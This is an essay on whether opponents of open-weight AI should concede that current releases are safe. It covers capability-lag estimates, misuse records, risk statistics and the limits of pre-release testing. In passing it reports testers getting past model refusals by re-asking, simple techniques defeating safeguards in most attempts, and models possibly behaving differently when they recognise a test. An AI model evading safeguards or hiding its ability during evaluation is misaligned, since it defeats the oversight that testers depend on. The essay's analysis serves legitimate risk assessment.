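# Why hard-line opponents of open-weight AI refuse to call today's releases safe for now

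## What would opponents be conceding, and who refuses?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers acquired in training that together determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone with the hardware can run and modify an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor, change or withdraw access. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, among them GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, and that some need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device.

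People who fear serious harm from advanced AI disagree about whether to concede that the open-weight models released so far were safe enough to publish. Some are willing to say so publicly and object only to releasing more capable models. Hard-liners oppose the open release of frontier weights, meaning those of the most capable models of the day, and refuse to make this concession.

### Why publication is permanent

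After launch, the developer of a closed model can still watch for misuse, screen requests and answers with classifiers, ban users, repair broken safeguards, or take the model offline. All of these depend on control over access. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) pointed out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer who releases the weights loses these options permanently, because copies can keep running on private systems that nobody monitors.

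Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one kind of safeguard that remains when the weights are released, but anyone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. When the model occasionally refused their hacking tasks, they got past the refusals by asking again.

Copies also spread fast. On 27 July 2026, the day the weights of Kimi K3 came out, seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison, 2026). The licence puts conditions on large hosting businesses, which is one reason the model's developer avoids the term "open source", but a licence doesn't stop people who are willing to break it.

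One of the strictest proposals in the field shows how permanent a release is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligent AI, built with anything like present methods, would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. The draft provides for chip registers, inspectors and, as a last resort, military strikes. It does not try to recall models already released, because Scher and colleagues judge it infeasible to stop people using published weights. It would only ban further training of older models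 above 10^23 operations.

Few people in the debate dispute any of this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research survey, lists irreversible spread among the field's basic difficulties when it describes what sets open-weight models apart. People disagree about what follows. A developer who wrongly withholds a model can publish it next year, but nobody can undo a wrong decision to publish. That asymmetry is a reason for caution about the next release, but it does not show that any past release was a mistake.

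### Kimi K3 and the capability lag

The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its weights on the 27th. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model to date, according to Caixin Global (2026). Shortly before the weights appeared, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of it and that Google's and Meta's were behind.

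Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had already weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs over the alleged theft of American research by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Much of the industry signed a letter opposing such restrictions. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, used K3 to argue against regulating American developers at all. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that American regulators have no direct control over what a Chinese lab publishes. The Chinese government's position was also unclear. Reuters had reported that officials there were looking at curbs on overseas access to China's best models, but Xi Jinping publicly committed the country to open-source AI in the week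 K3 was announced, as Lambert describes.

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured by the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. To estimate the lag in hacking skills, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the network, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025.

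Lambert's figure is for overall performance. He thought K3 had cut the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to "say 3-5 months", a judgement based on public rankings, not a controlled test. AISI had earlier estimated the general gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

These figures should be kept separate, because a model can be near the front in general and well behind in a particular skill, as K3 is in cyberattacks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the same simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 tasks that required turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on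 the target, while the best closed models did so in 20.

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that testers could access. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the models AI companies keep for internal use are much further ahead, at least in AI research, and that this gap is probably widening. That may well be true even while the gap that testers can measure narrows.

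The lag between closed and open models matters to the concession because it suggests how long any reassurance would last. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between August and November. AISI warned against this extrapolation because its tests could not show whether open developers would repeat the jump. Still, more open models would soon be released, and anyone who called the open releases safe in July was judging only those already available.

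### Three claims that travel together

People who ask opponents to agree that "the open releases so far have been safe" are usually asking them to accept three separate claims.

The record claim is that no open release so far has done catastrophic harm. Past incidents are the evidence for or against it. Someone can accept the claim and still think that open models have helped fraudsters and harassers, because it covers only catastrophic harm.

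The capability claim is that the models released so far could not cause catastrophic harm, no matter who had them or how they were modified. This is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it has to come from tests and from knowledge of how the models work. An absence of incidents is only weak support.

The candour claim is that opponents should say all this in public. It concerns how they should act, and it depends on what honesty requires and on how such a statement would affect arguments over later models.

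Opponents can accept the record claim without accepting the capability claim. We would expect a clean record if the models were harmless, but also if they were dangerous and nobody with the skill and motive had yet made full use of them. In the K3 tests, for example, the model completed the whole simulated attack by itself in one attempt out of ten, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody gives it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, and this ability is far from catastrophic, but the model had it whether or not any criminal had used it. AISI also acknowledged that its July tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably slightly understated what those models can do, because its staff had not worked on drawing out their best performance.

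Hard-line opponents can decline to say that today's open-weight models are incapable of causing a catastrophe without denying it. Denying it would mean claiming that some published model could cause one, which would need its own evidence. Their position requires only that nobody has shown these models to be incapable of it, and that nobody should therefore certify them as safe.

Someone can accept the other two claims and still reject the candour claim. They think today's models are harmless but expect the admission to be quoted out of context when a much stronger model is up for release. That is a forecast about politics, which no test of a model can confirm or refute. Someone unsure whether the models are harmless can withhold the concession in good faith, but this person is holding back a relevant belief for tactical reasons.

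### Where the named parties stand

The hard line is a minority view, even among people who worry about extinction. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander, a writer close to the AI safety movement, reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral". He knew of none that made opposition to open weights central to its work. A few had proposed policies that would end open-weight AI, but they treated this as collateral damage. Alexander called himself neutral too, mainly because he would rather save political capital for other fights. His account is an insider's impression, not a survey, and he asked readers to tell him of exceptions, but the published positions mostly support it.

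MIRI has publicly made a hedged version of the capability claim, even though it thinks the technology is so dangerous that one would expect it to take the hard line. *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC*, which it submitted to the US government in March 2024, granted that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk because their abilities were limited. It added that no reliable method exists to rule out unexpected capabilities after training, and that release is irreversible. The draft treaty of November 2025 takes a similar position. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to "current, safe AI applications", and they set their training limit below the level at which they expect danger from present algorithms. The limit is also slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model already in wide use, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train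 another model like it. They say this is a buffer against better algorithms. MIRI's Malo Bourgon went further before a committee of Canadian MPs. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he favours open-sourcing every model that does not carry the risks he had described, such as help with an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon.

PauseAI, a campaign group, belongs in the neutral column so far as its public record goes. Around the launch of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence in September 2025, PauseAI called for regulation of the race to build such systems. It does not appear to have taken a position on open weights as such. The author danielms makes explicit how the two questions come apart: stopping frontier development is necessary, banning open weights is not, and current open models are nowhere near able to improve themselves unaided. (danielms works for a company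 that serves open-weight models, and discloses it.)

The most categorical public refusal is the heading "Open Weight Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This", which Zvi Mowshowitz uses for items on the subject in his widely read weekly AI newsletter. The passage beneath it in *AI #176 Part 2*, from July 2026, is far more accommodating. Mowshowitz writes that some opponents had called for limits much too early, that defenders of open release deserve credit for their predictions, and that many of the feared threats "proved mostly harmless". He places the start of serious risk "somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Mythos", two of Anthropic's closed models. By AISI's measure, GLM-5.2, the open-weight model best at hacking at the time, had only caught up with the older Opus 4.6. So the text under the hard line's best-known slogan comes close to making the concession. The two are compatible if "unsafe"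 describes the practice of irreversible release rather than any model released so far, but a casual reader is unlikely to read it that way.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that the company had never sought a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic therefore holds a graduated position, accepting open release below some level of capability and opposing it or setting conditions on it above that level. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also takes a graduated position, objecting to publishing models able to create weapons of mass destruction, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release.

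Defenders of open release also disagree among themselves. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a December 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy, presented open weights as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. Hedlin accepts that open-weight models pose special safety problems and wants the United States to build safer ones. Lambert believes that even Mythos would have done relatively minor damage if Anthropic had published its weights in July 2026. But he expects much stronger models to bring real danger, and he thinks it very safe for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones arrive. He is close to Mowshowitz on the principle, but they differ over how strong a model must be to be dangerous.

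None of these writers sets out the full case for refusing the concession, so it has to be pieced together from several authors, some of whom reject the conclusion. AISI explains why release is permanent, MIRI doubts in its 2024 submission that tests can rule out hidden abilities, and Mowshowitz refuses in a heading to call the practice safe. The remaining arguments are political. One is that opponents who make the concession about weak models will be held to it when strong ones arrive. The other is that every open release gives more people a reason to resist limits.

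## What does the record of open releases so far show?

The length of the record is one reason to concede that today's releases are safe for now. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight releases, from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026. No known catastrophe has come from any of them, though some opponents warned of serious danger from models that now look weak.

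Open models have been used in crimes that have real victims but fall well short of catastrophe. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing fraudulent emails, which its seller had reportedly built on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. That October the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly published image generators to make sexual abuse images of children.

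### Harm compared with what?

Defenders of open release usually grant that criminals use open models and ask how much difference the models make. They call this difference marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what closed models, older open models and other sources already make possible. A fraudster without an open model can still copy old templates, hire a writer, or use a closed model whose provider fails to notice. If nine in ten frauds committed with open models would have happened anyway, the marginal harm is the remaining tenth. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for assessing risk this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They also found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

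The US government adopted the same test. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), to which MIRI had written that March, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and existing technology, and advised the government not to restrict publication at that time. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and it did not find that open weights were safe. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The leading open model that month was Meta's Llama 3.1, so people who cite the report today are citing a judgement about models two years older than GLM-5.3.

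Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten releases in a row each add one percentage point to an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack. Each looks harmless compared with the release before it, but together they add ten points. Comparing open models with closed ones can also mislead. If a closed model's developer screens users and bans abusers, an equally capable open model still gives criminals something new, even if the closed model has had the same ability for months.

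### A forecast that failed

By the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz, whose heading on open weights is uncompromising, counted himself among those whose early warnings had been wrong. He and many others had expected open models to cause expensive real-world damage well before they became as capable as they were that summer. Because that hadn't happened, he credits defenders of open release and faults the opponents who wanted limits so early. He still believes that open releases helped foreign competitors, but no longer thinks this was reason enough to oppose them.

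This is one commentator's account of his own expectations, and he does not say in that passage how much damage he had predicted or by when. Still, his admission counts against his own side and concerns a forecast that could have come true.

Mowshowitz puts the start of serious risk between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos, and there is a technical reason to put it there. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses in code. Earlier models had rarely managed to turn a software flaw into a working attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target. In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2, the best open model, below Opus 4.8 in hacking, so if Mowshowitz is right about where serious risk starts, open models had not yet reached it.

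Some security specialists thought the danger had already arrived. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expected attackers to get help with writing malware, finding unknown flaws and running long investment scams with little supervision. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought the agencies believed that nobody could limit powerful offensive AI to well-meaning users any longer.

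### GLM-5.3 reaches the line

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks for more safety testing. The company made the model by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

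On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because it feared misuse. The technology blogger Vonk (2026) reports the figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. The first test asked for a complete exploit of a known bug in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The second test set 100 tasks that each required taking full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. Anthropic took the rise from zero as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

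An Anthropic researcher also had the model examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer.

The first test supports near-parity with Mythos Preview fairly well. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of six successes in 410. The second test is weaker evidence of a threshold. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally good and solved four tasks between them, with no task solved by both, GLM-5.3 would solve all four about 6% of the time. The browser session makes luck a less likely explanation. So does a result described in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a similar file-stealing page aimed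 at Firefox users.

Anthropic's larger claim was about marginal risk. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, while also giving defenders a useful tool. Mythos Preview had been able to write such exploits since April, but criminals couldn't simply download it. The delay was also useful because defenders with access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 could no longer help anyone exploit the flaws they repaired before August, provided the target machine had been updated.

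### Objections to Anthropic's report

Twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI released its own assessment of GLM-5.3. It called the model the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but rated it clearly below the best American models. In CAISI's run of the same browser test, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1%, against 100% for the best American result. On another test, ExploitGym, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%. Vonk explains that these numbers look so unlike Anthropic's because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt.

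The two assessments are more compatible than their percentages make them seem. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before its release was late April, when Mythos Preview was new, so a model can match Mythos Preview and still be well behind the frontier of September. Epoch AI's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch's index combines several hacking tests, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up in writing exploits but not in hacking as a whole.

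Tests by the security company Irregular also found GLM-5.3 well behind the current frontier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

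Critics also pointed to Anthropic's motives, since it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk noted that the report ended with a request for governments to test the model's successors, and that it described the release as lacking meaningful safeguards without mentioning Z.ai's two-week delay. Supporters of open models have financial interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's Dario Amodei with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models and whose company sells the chips that run them. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to want independent tests, which CAISI and Epoch AI supplied. Their results support a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's headline. Within about two months of Mowshowitz saying where he expected serious risk to start, the best open model had reached that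 region, at least in writing exploits.

### What happened after the release

A few weeks after the weights came out, Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but saw this as an acceleration of existing trouble. He thought the people raising the alarm had made a testable prediction that was about to be proved wrong.

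People in the security industry used the name "Black October" for the rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that followed, which affected widely used software, including GitLab. Attackers also stole billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by his claim, but said that he was nervous, that he was no cyber expert, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also said some of the AI safety community had described the risk reasonably, and he thought Mowshowitz's April prediction of chaos was fair. He found the podcaster Rob Wiblin's description of Mythos falling into criminal hands as "an actual disaster" exaggerated.

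The events of October do not show that open weights caused the trouble. Disclosed vulnerabilities are often found and reported by defenders, who had been searching with closed models since April. At Binance, the attackers hijacked one of the exchange's own AI tools, and the security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the other steps of the attack had needed no AI. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Lambert pointed out that a criminal using the Firefox exploit must still get victims to visit the malicious page.

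The clearest reported attack is also hard to attribute to an open-weight model. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is software that lets a model take actions, and open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the phrase alone doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

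Uncertainty about misuse is hard to avoid with open releases. Nobody keeps central logs of how people use open models on private machines, so some misuse will never be recorded.

### How much can quiet years prove?

Whether a clean record is reassuring depends on how often the feared event was expected to happen. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made one of the few estimates specific enough to check. He thought that releasing open models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world that has no such open models and where closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons.

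Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year is an average. Most years would have no attack on that scale, and the average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. If such pandemics accounted for all the expected deaths, the yearly chance of one would be 100,000 divided by 30 million, or about 0.33%. He wrote that the chance would rise by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, which accounts for somewhat more than 30,000 expected deaths. The rest could come from pandemics worse than COVID-19 or from smaller attacks.

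Greenblatt called the 0.1% estimate very uncertain and said it depended on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader objected that terrorists have long had cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but thought a handful of attempts would be enough to support an estimate this small. Another reader thought the estimate was too low.

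If the event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, the chance of three quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)³. The table compares several values of *p* with the view that there is no risk. Its last column gives the probability that the risk is real after three quiet years, assuming even odds between the two views at the start.

| Yearly chance of the event | Chance of three quiet years | Probability the risk is real, starting from 50% |
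|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 49.9% |
| 0.33% | 99.0% | 49.7% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11.1% |

Anyone who predicted a 50% yearly chance of serious, visible harm should have lost most of their confidence after three years without any. But those years are almost no evidence against Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year, because they were 99% likely even if he is right. It would take about 208 such years to halve the odds in favour of his figure. Even a 10% yearly risk, which most people would find intolerable, is only slightly less plausible after three quiet years.

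The real record is weaker evidence than the table implies, because only the time since a model capable of the harm became public should count. In 2025 Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that o3, then one of the best closed models, could help amateurs to this degree when testers drew out its full ability. It is therefore unlikely that any open model had been above that level for three years by December 2026. For most of the time since LLaMA's release, the open models available could not have caused the event.

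The same correction applies to hacking. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for little more than a month when Lambert cited the lack of visible change. Even if the yearly chance of a major disaster were 50%, the chance of no disaster would be 94% over one month and 84% over three. His observation was therefore evidence against predictions of immediate collapse, but very weak evidence against predictions of collapse within a few years.

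Untraced misuse weakens the evidence further. If the chance of a serious incident is 50% each year but only half of such incidents would ever be linked to an open model, the yearly chance of one appearing in the record is 25%, and the chance of three apparently quiet years rises from 12.5% to 42%. People would notice a pandemic or a national blackout, but investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used.

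### Which predictions failed?

The forecast that has most clearly failed is that open models at the level of Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek R1 would soon cause frequent, expensive and visible harm. Those models have been public for well over a year, and many people have had the means and a motive to abuse them. Opponents who made that forecast should say it was wrong, as Mowshowitz did. The evidence so far also counts against the prediction that a widely available model like Mythos would bring down public infrastructure within weeks, though GLM-5.3 is only an approximate test and little time has passed.

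The record so far has not refuted predictions of a rare disaster, and a few more years without one would not either. A critic of Greenblatt's estimate has to dispute its inputs: how much a model helps an amateur, how many people would try, and how well screening of synthetic DNA orders would stop them. Experiments and intelligence work can help estimate these inputs, though tests of a model have limits.

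The record also doesn't cover abilities that no published model is known to have. Greenblatt thought that open release at the level he was assessing would probably do more good than harm, despite the deaths, because outside researchers could use the models to study how to control more powerful AI. He expected the harm to outweigh the good once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Mowshowitz recounts that some advocates of openness have said all would be well even if open models were superintelligent. The record covers only three and a half years of weaker models, so it doesn't test their claim or Greenblatt's.

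## Can tests before release show that a model is safe to publish?

Past releases offer little evidence about a new, stronger model. To judge one, developers run dangerous-capability tests, which check whether it could seriously help someone cause mass harm. Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, after testing whether it could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and whether people could lose control of it.

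Hard-liners think pre-release tests are too weak to justify an irreversible decision. The best public evidence on how often these tests might miss something comes from biology.

### How a test works, and where it can fail

A tester first defines a threat by deciding who might attempt what, and with which resources. Many biological tests assume a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the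 answers. A model might therefore pass a test designed for novices and still be dangerous when used by someone with that training.

Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that needs some of the same skills. A proxy may be much easier than a real attack, because it leaves out finding equipment, avoiding notice and getting many steps right in a row. It may instead be harder, if an attacker could use a simpler method than the one in the test. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, is largely about the gap between such measurements and an estimate of actual risk. Some recent proxies are more realistic. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one in which an outside company used harmless organisms to measure how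 much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's model could carry out by itself.

The tester then has to draw out the most the model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can greatly change a result. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure what it knew. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the experts' level of about 20%.

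Mistakes in scoring can hide ability too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that when the company tested Beam and 12 other open models, some copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, so the marking software treated clear answers as missing. The company corrected for this, but on three of its four tests of biological knowledge it still counted refusals as wrong answers, even though users of an open-weight model can train the refusals away. Scores can also be too high. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reports that an early version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, overstated what models could do.

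Last, the tester compares the result with a threshold, the level at which the developer would withhold the model or add protections. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" in all four risk areas, meaning that it did not materially add to the threats posed by comparable open-weight models. Like other marginal-risk comparisons, this kind of threshold can allow small increases in risk to add up over successive releases. Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the same kind of comparison for gpt-oss, but for this reason they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

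Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, provided that the marking is sound and the model had not already seen the answers. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have refused, lacked a useful tool or needed a better prompt. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and methods found after release can make the model more capable.

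### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

A tester can show that a model has a dangerous ability with one convincing success. To rule the ability out, the tester has to show that no realistic attacker would succeed with any method they could plausibly find, and failed attempts can't fully show that.

Anthropic ran into this problem in May 2025, when it released the closed model Claude Opus 4. It said it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was most worried about biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices in the company's own trials planned how to acquire such weapons notably better with AI help, and that this contributed to the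 decision to put the model under stricter protections.

Anthropic's statement means that its tests could no longer clear Opus 4. Anthropic did not say that the model could give such help. People on both sides of the open-weights debate can misquote the statement, either as an admission that the model was dangerous or as a formality.

A company with a closed model can respond to such a result by releasing the model under stricter protections, as Anthropic did, but the developer of an open-weight model can only choose whether to publish it or withhold it.

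It is much easier to rule out danger when a model is weak. Wallace and colleagues also had gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed model o3 try to break into a set of simulated computer networks, and neither completed any of them without hints. They argue that poor results like these are a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own. When a model fails at such basic steps, tests can support the capability claim, that the model could not cause a catastrophe no matter who had it. Tests support that claim less as models improve and stop failing at these steps.

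### The Virology Capabilities Test

By the spring of 2025, AI models had mostly stopped making easy mistakes in virology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with researchers at other institutions to build the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images, and focuses on working out why an experiment has failed. The questions cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but leave out openly hazardous material.

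Each question lists four to ten statements, and the person or model must select every correct one and no others. Guessing earns very little, because there are 15 ways to choose at least one statement from four and 1,023 ways to choose from ten. In SecureBio's tests of this kind, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

Even so, TIME reported that virologists with PhDs averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model did better than 94% of the expert virologists. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, and the best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. In April 2026 SecureBio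 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, and it scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

As long as models knew less practical virology than virologists, a developer could argue that they had little to teach an amateur. These scores remove that reassurance for the best models. The scores don't show that the models are dangerous, since a model that scores 52% can't do the physical laboratory work that a virologist who scores 22% can.

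Many open models now also outscore the median expert, at least in the neighbouring field of molecular biology. SecureBio's test for that field works in the same way, and a score of 33% beats the median expert. All 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison scored higher than that. The lowest scored 43.2%, Beam 48.5% and Kimi K3, the highest, 59.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% when SecureBio tested it in April. Different organisations ran the tests, so the three-point difference between K3 and GPT-5.5 means little, but the scores do not suggest a large gap between open and closed models in this kind of knowledge.

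### Can novices use what the models know?

A more direct approach is to give some novices an AI model and others only the internet, and compare how well they do. Researchers call the difference uplift. Two studies from February 2026 measured it, one in a laboratory and one on computers, and their results look very different.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and without being taught the techniques. The researchers randomly chose which participants could use the leading models from Anthropic,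 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. The others had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share succeeded at growing cells with AI (68.8%) than without it (55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain that difference. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes everything from some harm to a novice's chances to more than doubling them.

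People who think the danger is exaggerated can fairly cite this trial, which was well designed. AI models that outscored most virologists on written questions made no visible difference to who finished. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

But the trial is weak evidence that uplift is absent. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on those tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 12%. They had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

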